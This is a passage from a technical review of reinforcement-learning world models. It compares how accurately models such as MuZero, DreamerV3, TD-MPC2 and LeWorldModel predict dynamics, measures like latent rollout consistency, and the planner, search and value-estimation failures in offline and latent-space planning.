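Lu and colleagues made such a comparison after noticing that the models often lost track of the ball in Pong. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can lose it and still reconstruct almost all of the image correctly. They trained two versions of each world model on the same 100,000 steps of recorded play, with the same number of updates. The only difference was that one version had an extra penalty for reconstructing the ball badly. They then trained the same kind of image-based policy in every frozen model, with three training seeds for each version.

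With the penalty, average real return rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3's model, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND's, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER's and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus's. STORM's stayed at −21.0, as we might expect if its main fault is a poor response to actions. Lu and colleagues used these same scores to choose each model's penalty strength, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. They still suggest that poor modelling of the ball was part of the problem.

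The recorded data also made a large difference. When Simulus's model trained without the penalty, the new policies averaged −16.8 if the training data came from games that DIAMOND had played and +1.0 if it came from games that STORM had played. DIAMOND's model did worse with STORM's games, where the average fell from −9.6 to −19.7. A single frozen-model score therefore isn't enough to tell a weak design from unsuitable data.

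In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders that other researchers had already trained, keeping the encoders' weights fixed. Three had learned to compress images so that a decoder can restore the pixels, and the other three were "semantic" encoders, trained to capture the content of images. For each encoder, they trained a world model on the same set of about 60,000 robot demonstrations, with the same prediction network and schedule apart from a small addition for the larger semantic latents.

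They then ran two tests. In one, an existing robot policy acted inside each model's generated video, and two vision-language models judged whether the policy completed its task. In the other, a planner received the start and end of a real four-step movement and had to recover the actions that connected them.

| Encoder | Type | Success inside the generated video | Error in recovered actions |
|---|---|---|---|
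| VAE | Reconstruction | 16.9% | 0.612 |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 17.5% | 0.543 |
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 24.4% | 0.661 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 34.4% | 0.424 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 21.2% | 0.474 |
| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 32.5% | 0.523 |

The success rates are hard to interpret as evidence about control. The policy was fixed, so it learned nothing, and it acted only in generated video. A model that generates successes too readily would score well on this measure, and *GroundedDream* found two robot world models with that fault. Without success rates from a real robot, we can't tell whether 34% or 17% is closer to the truth.

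The errors in recovered actions are firmer evidence because the correct actions come from real recordings. All three semantic encoders did better than all three reconstruction encoders. With a larger prediction network, the gap in success rates narrowed, but VAE and Cosmos still recovered single-step actions less accurately than every semantic encoder.

Compressing the semantic latents to 96 numbers per image patch raised V-JEPA 2.1's success rate slightly, from 34.4% to 36.2%, but also increased its error in recovered actions from 0.424 to 0.548. The best latent for generating convincing attempts at a task may therefore differ from the best one for choosing precise movements.

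### Comparing robot world models by the policies they improve

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* compares how much policies improve with each of two world models. CtrlWorld was trained only on expert demonstrations. WorldSync, the paper's own model, was also trained on failures, altered movements and other non-expert actions, with two extra training signals that tie the generated video to the robot's commands.

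Both models went through the same improvement procedure, starting from the same policy. In each round, the policy made 30 attempts at the task in a physics simulator, and the world model trained further on the results. The policy then generated 3,000 imagined attempts inside the model. Two filters kept only the attempts that appeared to make progress and whose motion matched the commanded actions. The policy trained on these attempts, its own successes, and expert demonstrations.

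On a bin-emptying task, both policies started with a 52% success rate over 100 simulated episodes. After two rounds, the policy trained with WorldSync reached 65% and the one trained with CtrlWorld reached 57%. The differences were larger on four real-robot tasks, with 25 attempts each.

| Task | Starting policy | After training with CtrlWorld | After training with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
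| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

One attempt equals four percentage points, so the gaps on single tasks are three to six attempts. Across all tasks, the starting policies succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts, those trained with CtrlWorld in 61 and those trained with WorldSync in 78. The policies trained with WorldSync had the highest success rate on every task.

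The procedure depended heavily on the filters. When the researchers reproduced an earlier version of the procedure without the filters, using CtrlWorld on a different task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%. With the filters, WorldSync also produced more accepted practice attempts in the first round of the simulated task (553 against 452), which may account for some of its advantage.

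The comparison matches only the policy side. The two world models differ in architecture, training signals and data, so the results favor WorldSync as a whole without showing which difference mattered. Both models also kept learning from new attempts in every round, so neither was tested while frozen. A version of CtrlWorld trained on the same wider range of actions would have been a closer comparison. Its error in following commands was 0.029, compared with 0.038 for the expert-trained version and 0.023 for WorldSync, but the researchers did not test how much it could improve a policy.

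## Whether successful agents predict their environment accurately

A policy can learn a useful skill inside a model that gets the environment's dynamics wrong. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, consider balancing a pole on a cart when the pole is already nearly upright. A small table of coefficients describes how the pole and cart move. One can fill in this table at random, work out a controller that balances the pole it describes, and then use that controller on the actual pole. For many different random tables, the controller still works, even though the model has the wrong pole length and cart mass and its predictions are useless.

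Freeman and colleagues also trained agents to swing up a hanging pole, which is harder than balancing one because the agent must add energy and then remove it near the top. They trained the policy and the model together to earn real reward, with no loss term penalizing inaccurate predictions. At most steps, the policy received the model's prediction of the next observation instead of the real one. The agents could still solve the task when they saw one real observation in ten, and solved it about half the time when they saw one in twenty.

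Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch inside these models, as in a frozen-model test. In one model, the pole comes to rest at a tilt, which a real pole can't do. A policy trained in this model could still swing up the real pole, but it balanced it only for a while before it fell. The model represented the swing-up well but got the balancing wrong. They think this is because an occasional real observation was enough to keep the pole balanced during the model's training, so only the swing-up relied on the model.

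*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the gap between prediction accuracy and control performance that later appeared in the Push-T experiments. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed later work and concluded that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of an agent's actions.

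### How well MuZero's model predicts returns

MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, not at predicting the next latent, so a fair test of its model is whether it predicts returns correctly. He and colleagues ran this test on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, with 20 to 30 trained agents per task. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $\hat r_k$ that the model predicts with the rewards $r_k$ that the environment gives:

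$$\text{value error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_k\right|$$

He et al. tested sequences of up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to 5 in Breakout, which is as far as the model runs forward during training. When the actions came from MuZero's own policy, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with the sequence length $h$. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

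They also evaluated every possible short sequence of actions, such as all 256 sequences of eight pushes in Cart Pole. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. Models saved early in training also made large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander when used to evaluate policies the same agent learned later. This limits how much planning can help, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

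MuZero normally guides its search with a policy prior, the probabilities that its policy network assigns to each action. To test the model alone, He and colleagues replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. In Cart Pole, this unguided search had some success, though much less than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

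With the prior restored, searching in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the prior. He and colleagues explain that the prior keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They checked this in Cart Pole and found smaller value errors along the paths the guided search explored. They speculate that MuZero succeeds partly because the model gives it a richer way to represent values and policies, and less because planning finds new behavior.

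These searches were weaker than MuZero's usual search because they lacked its value network. The complete system did much better than its policy network alone throughout training, but He and colleagues point out that the value network may account for some of that gain.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) later studied how MuZero plays well despite these errors. They trained it on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, together with a decoder that turns latents back into boards or screens. In Atari, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for about five steps and then drifted. In the board games, the decoded positions followed the real game much better, even when the model ran forward from the first move.

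MuZero's search averages the values of many imagined positions. Guei and colleagues found that this reduces the error in Go, where the model overestimates some values and underestimates others. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors eventually stopped growing. Averaging can't remove an error that is always too high or always too low. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man the scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

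The latents in this study may be more accurate than those of the original MuZero because training rewarded good reconstructions and, in the Atari games, agreement between predicted and encoded latents.

### Two conditions for faithful dynamics

Predicting returns is a weaker requirement than predicting the environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define the stronger requirement for environments without randomness. Let $s_t$ be the environment's state, $z_t$ the latent encoded from the observations so far, and $\hat f$ the latent dynamics. A model is faithful if, after a short initial period of observation, it meets two conditions:

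$$\hat f(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_t=z'_{t'}\;\Rightarrow\;s_t=s'_{t'}$$

The dynamics condition, on the left, requires that predicting the next latent gives the same result as letting the environment take a step and then encoding the outcome. The state condition, on the right, requires that two situations share a latent only if they are the same state. In the corridor, a constant latent meets the dynamics condition because its next value is always the same, but it fails the state condition. A latent that records the position and the lamp meets the state condition, but it fails the dynamics condition if the model predicts that every move covers two cells.

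Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the dynamics condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode, run the latent dynamics forward for $H$ steps with the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent $\hat z_H$ with the latent $z_H$ encoded from the real observations. Over many test episodes,

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum\lVert z_H-\hat z_H\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert z_H-\bar z_H\rVert^2},$$

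where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded latent at step $H$. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% is what a model would get by always predicting the average. If the encoded latents have a variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 1, the score is 75%.

A latent that discards most of the state can be easy to predict, so a high LRC is not enough. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also train probes to read positions and velocities from the latent to check the state condition. Accurate decoding is evidence that the condition holds, but it doesn't prove it.

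The researchers used simulated failures to show why neither measurement is enough alone. They gave a planner the task of swinging up a pole, with the true simulator as its model instead of a learned one, and added controlled amounts of noise.

- **Noisy transitions, exact encoding.** The state could be decoded perfectly at every noise level, but reward fell together with LRC.
- **Noisy transitions, scrambled coordinates.** A neural-network probe still decoded the state perfectly while reward and LRC fell. A linear probe did poorly even without noise, so its score said little about reward.
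- **Exact transitions, noisy encoding.** Decoding stayed good and reward could stay high while LRC collapsed, because small encoding errors grew over the rollout.

In the two cases with noisy transitions, a researcher who relied on the neural-network probe would have missed the fault. The case with noisy encoding shows that a low LRC score doesn't prove that the transition function is wrong, and doesn't always mean poor control. The planner started again from a new observation at every decision, which probably limited the harm to control.

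### High reward with poor latent prediction

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. Pendulum and CartPole require swinging a hanging pole upright and balancing it, and Reacher requires moving the tip of a two-link arm to a target. They trained each system both on images and on the simulator's state variables, with four seeds per combination. They computed LRC from 1,000 test episodes of random actions for each task.

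With images as input, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their latent predictions could be poor after only a few steps. LeWorldModel has no policy or value function that could compensate for poor predictions, and it failed to solve the tasks from images.

In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) report figures from a similar comparison by the same research group. Their own system, also called world2vec, learns without rewards by predicting how its latent changes over 10 to 40 steps. Like LeWorldModel, it plans towards an encoded goal. The table shows LRC one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks, and the reward on each task out of a maximum of 1,000. All systems learned from images.

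| System | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| World2vec | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 had the best reward on Pendulum and nearly the best on CartPole, despite an average LRC of only 15.5%. World2vec had by far the highest LRC but failed at CartPole, so consistent latent predictions don't guarantee good control. The test episodes used random actions, as did world2vec's training data, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from episodes they played themselves. This probably favors world2vec on LRC, but it doesn't affect the rewards.

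World2vec also reports a latent that met only one of the two conditions for faithful dynamics. A second version of the system, with a different safeguard against collapse, reached an LRC of 88.9% on CartPole, but a probe could explain only 38.9% of the variation in the state. The latent was predictable partly because it had lost so much information about the state.

To look beyond three tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider analysed a single large TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 control tasks, using state variables as input. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11 (p = 0.56). On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward but had an LRC close to zero. LRC tended to be lower for bodies with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53).

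Thirty tasks are enough to make a strong positive correlation unlikely. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.45 to 0.26. But the comparison is between tasks, and some bodies are harder to predict than others, so it can't show whether a more accurate model of a given body would lead to a better policy for it.

### What the value and policy networks contribute

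If TD-MPC2's latent dynamics are poor, its success must come from another part of the system. The candidates are its output networks, or heads, for reward, value and policy. The planner normally looks only three steps ahead and relies on the value head to estimate later rewards.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed all three heads and planned with the frozen latent dynamics alone. A probe decoded each predicted latent into physical quantities, and the planner searched for actions that brought these quantities close to a goal, such as an upright pole at rest. They tried planning horizons of up to 75 steps.

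On Pendulum and CartPole, this planner did little better than random actions when it planned at most 10 steps ahead, because a swing-up takes longer than that. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps, models trained on state variables matched the complete system's reward of about 900, while models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough for a reward of about 950 with either kind of input.

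The heads therefore compensate for latent dynamics that are inaccurate over long horizons. The complete system doesn't need an accurate 50-step prediction, because its value head estimates the expected return from a half-raised pole. Some of the drop in performance without the heads could come from the probe, which may inaccurately decode imagined latents that differ from encoded ones. The same procedure worked well for models trained on state variables, so it can't explain the whole drop.

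MuZero's policy prior compensates for model errors by steering the search away from actions that the model predicts badly, whereas TD-MPC2's value head reduces how far ahead the planner needs to predict. The policies that failed when researchers retrained them in frozen Atari models started with neither a trained value function nor a trained policy.

An agent might also store accurate information about its environment outside its latent dynamics. Letcher and colleagues recovered transition models from agents' action values and compared agents with networks of different sizes on the Reacher task. Agents with higher returns had more accurate recovered models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98). Policies trained in the more accurate models also did better on new goals.

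Success and accurate prediction were correlated in these agents, even though they had no explicit world model. However, both may have improved because the networks were larger. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite this work when they suggest that TD-MPC2's value and policy networks may hold predictive information that its latent dynamics lack, but they did not try to extract it. For now, low LRC is evidence that an agent's latent dynamics are inaccurate, and weaker evidence that the agent as a whole predicts poorly.

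### Why image-based models predict badly

The same systems predicted better when they received state variables, so part of the problem lies in learning from images. Probes read positions from the latents with errors of 0–7% in most cases, where 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled data. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were consistently larger for image-based models, which have to infer velocity from several images.

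To test whether missing velocities explain the poor predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-based CartPole models the true velocities with each observation they encoded. The models still had to predict later velocities themselves. TD-MPC2's LRC at 10 steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWorldModel's from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but the network that predicts the next code did not.

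Better predictions did not reliably increase reward. TD-MPC2's reward changed little, and LeWorldModel's rose only from 151 to 178. LeWorldModel already predicted 10 steps ahead almost perfectly, but swinging up the pole takes coordinated actions over many more steps than that.

Another experiment made information harder to use without removing any of it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's state variables with up to three layers of a fixed, reversible transformation. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three, and its LRC fell too. A model can therefore predict badly even when its observations contain everything it needs. The same problem could arise with images, which are also complicated transformations of the state.

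In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, training world2vec on longer predictions raised its LRC on CartPole from zero with one-step training to 95.2% with 40-step training. The remaining difficulty seems specific to images, because the system scored about 700 to 850 on CartPole when given scrambled state variables instead.

### Whether faithfulness is too strict a standard

Supporters of control tests can reply that an agent doesn't need faithful dynamics. The state condition requires a latent to retain all information, even about a lamp that never affects reward. The dynamics condition excludes systems like MuZero, whose loss doesn't require a predicted latent to match an encoded one. You et al. likewise conclude from their bound on planning costs that a low average prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for good control.

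This reply's point about irrelevant detail is weak for the three tasks that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose. Pendulum's state is the pole's angle and angular velocity, and a controller needs both. Image-based latents might still contain irrelevant visual detail that is hard to predict, so the researchers decoded the predicted latents into physical quantities and scored those instead. The scores of most image-based models were less extreme, but high reward still occurred with inaccurate rollouts. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also train their predicted latents to match encoded ones, so a low LRC means that they did poorly at part of their own training objective.

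The reply is stronger when applied to prediction length. A planner that looks three steps ahead and then observes the environment again doesn't need an accurate 30-step rollout, so a low LRC at 30 steps is not a defect in control. But the planner's success is also not evidence that its long predictions are accurate, and anyone who wants to use the model for a different purpose would have to test them separately.

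Another objection is that random actions are an unfair test, because a model trained with a skilled agent may be accurate only near that agent's usual behavior. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the measurements on episodes from each system's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case except image-based LeWorldModel on Reacher, where it levelled off near 70% instead of collapsing.

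This answers the objection only in part, because LRC measures error relative to the variance of the latents. If the squared error is 0.01 and the variance is 0.10, LRC is 90%. If a skilled controller makes its episodes more alike and the variance falls to 0.02, the same error gives an LRC of 50%. An agent could therefore score lower on its own episodes even if its predictions there are just as accurate in absolute terms, or more so.

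The three main tasks are also small, deterministic and easy to measure, and the study covers only three families of models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies accurate dynamics. One clear counterexample refutes that assumption as a general rule, but these results can't show how often it fails in larger or partly random environments.

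Their abstract makes the stronger claim that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. Given CartPole's state variables, LeWorldModel solved the task with a reward of 757, an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and velocity errors below 1%. It planned with its latent dynamics and had no value or policy head to compensate for errors. TD-MPC2 also earned a high reward on this task from images, but with an LRC of only 29.6% at 10 steps.

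## What a failed control test shows

LeWorldModel solved CartPole when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave it the simulator's state variables, but failed when it had to learn from images. Even with a good latent, it could have failed because of the learning algorithm, the planner or the planning cost, so the failure alone does not show that the latent it learned from images is bad.

In the earlier example of 1,000 latents, half were adequate. Under the strict version of the control test, 10% of the adequate latents and 95% of the inadequate ones failed. A latent that fails this test is therefore inadequate with probability 475/525, or about 0.90. If a poor planner raises the failure rate among adequate latents to 60%, that probability drops to 475/775, or about 0.61, which is not far above the initial 0.50.

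### Methods that fail with a perfect model

Offline model-based methods learn a model from a fixed set of recordings, then train a policy on short imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. Many of them also lower the reward wherever the model seems uncertain, because their designers attributed poor results to model errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties became zero and all these methods became the same procedure.

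The table gives scores for simulated robots, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The second part of each name describes who produced the recordings. MOBILE was among the strongest existing methods, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
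| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

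MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets when it was given a perfect model. Model error can't explain the drop, and neither can a bad encoder, because the agents receive the robot's state directly.

The five-cell corridor, with its goal in cell 5, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the model is exact, the recordings contain only cells 3 and 4, and each rollout lasts two steps. A rollout can reach cell 1 only by starting in cell 3 and moving left twice. It then ends, so the agent never tries an action from cell 1.

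The value of moving left from cell 2 is still the discount factor, 0.9, times the estimated value of cell 1. The correct value of cell 1 is 0.729, but an untrained network might output 10. Moving left then appears to be worth 9 in cell 2, 8.1 in cell 3 and 7.29 in cell 4, while moving right from cell 4 to the goal is worth 1. The agent therefore moves away from the goal, and more training on the same two-step rollouts never tests the estimate for cell 1. With three-step rollouts, the agent would act from cell 1 and the estimate would fall.

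Sims and colleagues call a state like cell 1 an edge-of-reach state. Some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it earlier. Training uses its value to update the values of other states but never updates that state's own value. The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it moves toward the states whose values are most overestimated. In a neural network, raising the value of one state can also raise the values of similar states, so the estimates can keep growing.

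Two further results support this explanation. In a small two-dimensional environment with exact dynamics, Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which changed the values of 0.4% of states and fixed the failure completely. They also found that value estimates exceeded $10^{10}$ when training in a learned model without penalties. With a discount of 0.99, exploiting the model's errors could produce such values only if the model predicted rewards of around $10^8$ per step, but the predicted rewards were below 10 and close to the real ones.

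RAVL trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update. Their estimates tend to differ for states that none of the networks has trained on, so using the lowest counteracts overestimation there. RAVL performs well with either model, as the table shows.

The older penalties apparently worked because they also penalized edge-of-reach states, which their designers had not intended. Models tend to be uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states usually lie. In three datasets, the correlation between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was between 0.27 and 0.49. These correlations are modest, but the collapse under true dynamics is strong evidence that the penalties did more than compensate for model errors. A control test can therefore fail even when the model is perfect, and a method can pass for reasons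 unrelated to how it handles model errors.

The problem is less likely to persist when an agent keeps collecting data. If the agent in the corridor walked to cell 1, that cell would enter the replay buffer, and later rollouts could start there. Sims and colleagues leave the effect on such agents to future work.

Later work supports their account of short rollouts. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the penalties and let rollouts run until the model became too uncertain, often for 64 to 512 steps. Longer rollouts give less weight to the value estimate at the end. With a discount of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Their system, NEUBAY, was competitive with leading methods across 33 datasets, while versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated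 values. Short rollouts limit the build-up of model errors, as Janner and colleagues found, but make the policy depend more on value estimates.

Ignoring everything beyond a short horizon causes a different failure, in which the learner finds the best policy for the wrong objective. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task in which a greedy action earns a reward at every step and then brings a large penalty just after the learner's horizon. With a horizon of 10 steps, rewards of 1 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy appears to earn 10 but actually earns 11 − 100 = −89.

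### A failure that looked fundamental

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied MBPO, Janner and colleagues' method of adding imagined transitions to the training data of SAC, a model-free learner. On six of 15 tasks from a standard set of simulated robots, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned them without the imagined transitions. Again, the agents received the true state. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried remedies for overestimated values, inaccurate models and networks that stop learning, but none worked consistently, and they concluded that the performance gap was fundamental.

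Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced MBPO's failures to two faults in how it trains its model. One network predicts both the reward and the change in state, and a difference in scale between these targets kept it from learning the reward. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, it predicted rewards near zero even for successful behavior. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the model's output less reliable. Correcting both faults let MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. A failure can therefore persist through many attempted repairs and still have a simple cause unrelated to the state representation.

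### When latent distance misleads the planner

LeWorldModel's planner minimizes latent distance to the goal. When LeWorldModel did poorly at moving between two rooms, Maes and colleagues suspected that its latents were at fault.

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed on this task and changed only the planner's cost function. A linear probe explained 99.8% of the variation in the agent's position using two directions of the 192-dimensional latent. To avoid an unfair advantage, they fitted the probe without the recordings that supplied the test cases. They then had the planner measure distance along only those two directions, or along all the others. The planner made 120 attempts with each cost function.

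| Distance used as the planning cost | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole latent | 3.3% |
| The two position directions | 89.2% |
| All other directions | 1.7% |

The latent contained the position, but position made up only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance to the goal. If that squared distance is 100, a plan that puts the agent exactly on the goal reduces it by about 0.6, which is less than the effect of a 1% change in everything else. In the one model tested with a larger search, planning with the whole latent still succeeded only 2.5% of the time, despite over three times as many candidate plans per round and twice as many rounds.

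Maes and colleagues may still be right that the environment has too little variety. If so, the penalty that keeps latents spread out could make the distances between them largely reflect variation unrelated to position. The fault would be in the latent's geometry rather than in the information it contains.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) measured this geometry in a reproduction of LeWorldModel. Between about 80 and 300 units from the goal, latent distance hardly changed, and beyond about 120 units it fell slightly as true distance grew. A planner could therefore lower its cost by moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

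Singh then trained a small network to predict how many steps separate two recorded images and used its output as the cost. Success for goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%, with the same encoder and dynamics. A cost based on the straight-line distance between decoded positions reached only 88%, probably because it ignores the wall between the rooms.

With the weights Maes and colleagues released, the learned cost raised success only from 14% to 34%, while the position cost reached 70%. Singh attributes the difference to predicted latents that drift from encoded ones, which the learned cost handles badly. Each checkpoint came from one training run, and the test used one environment. Li and colleagues found smaller gains in Push-T, where the best combined cost raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away.

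Planning by distance to a target can fail even when the distance comes from the true state. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead, using the real simulator and the true distances of a robot's hand and objects from their targets. Over 16 tasks, its success rate fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets 20 steps away. A learned model reached 40% on the distant targets. A researcher who saw only that score might attribute the failures to the model's latent state, which had lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point.

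The cost function is based on the assumption that every good action brings the robot closer to the target, but a robot may have to move its gripper away from an object before grasping it. For distant goals, planning as far ahead as the goal raised the learned model's success rate from 30% to 47%. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76%.

In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 workshop paper, Vesessook and Yang report a similar difference in a two-room task with a distant door. Planning succeeded 26.5% of the time with the best scoring function that reduces each plan to one number, and 78.8% to 92.7% of the time with waypoints, which are intermediate targets. They also identify a timing problem that arises when a planner scores the state at the end of a long plan but executes only the first few actions before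 replanning. Scoring the state at the point where the planner replans fixed the failures in Push-T and the standard two-room task.

### When the search misses good plans

Waypoints help only if the planner chooses good ones. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a two-level planner that chooses intermediate latents as waypoints and then searches for actions that reach them. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added such a planner to LeWorldModel without changing the original model. The success rate on Push-T goals 50 steps away fell from 52.7% to 38.7%.

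When Caselli and colleagues took the subgoals from real recordings instead, success rose to 73.3%, so the original latent and low-level planner could support much better control. The high-level planner's own subgoals were blurred when decoded into images and left object positions unclear. Its plans had a very low predicted error at the goal (0.011) but a large error at the first subgoal (0.347, compared with 0.081 for recorded actions), an example of model exploitation. Restricting the search to plans close to recorded ones and following the chosen subgoals in order raised success to 64.0%. For goals 75 steps away, choosing new subgoals along the way worked better than following a fixed list.

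Ordinary planners can miss good plans too. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWorldModel's learned dynamics with the true dynamics but kept its encoder, cost and search budget. Success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on a two-room task and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube task. In 86 of 87 failed two-room episodes and 127 of 139 failed cube episodes, none of the candidate plans they checked reached the goal. With the learned dynamics, starting the search from similar demonstrations and adding a learned score for promising actions raised success to 99.2% on the two-room task and 94.7% on the cube task.

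When a planner finds no good candidates, the cost function may still be the cause, because these planners use it to decide where to search next. In the two-room experiments by Li and colleagues, the best candidates made 128 pixels of progress when the learned cost guided the search, compared with 38 pixels when latent distance did.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, turn the comparison of planners into a bound. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, cost and computing budget. The rest of a planner's failure rate is search error:

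$$\text{failure rate} = \text{model error} + \text{search error}$$

Nobody can test every planner, but any better planner lowers the upper bound on model error to its own failure rate. Yin and colleagues found one by looking at how two of their three models take in actions, which is in blocks of five. The standard planner samples the five actions independently, so they partly cancel out. The new planner repeats one action through the block. Across 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors (at least 38% with 95% confidence). The other 61 might also be search errors. Because this definition of model error includes the planning cost, any failures caused by a misleading latent distance would count as model error.

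### What would justify blaming the latent

Some failures come from the world model, but a planner can also fail because its search misses a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on short tasks with a known successful plan. If the planner's cost ranks the known plan above everything the planner tried, the planner would have chosen that plan had its search found it. This was true of 29 of 34 failures in Push-T for one model and 23 of 28 for another.

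On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known plan never ranked above the planner's candidates. Jia and colleagues then calculated the cost from the image each plan actually produced. Successes had a lower cost than failures in 94% of comparisons, so the encoder and the distance were sound. When they used the predicted latent instead, this figure fell to 54%, close to chance. The fault was in the latent dynamics, so a better encoder would probably not have fixed it. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* also traces a driving agent's failure to the dynamics. A probe's score fell from 0.85 on encoded latents to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps (chance is 0.5). The probe was trained only on encoded latents, so some of that drop could come from a change in how the latent stores the information.

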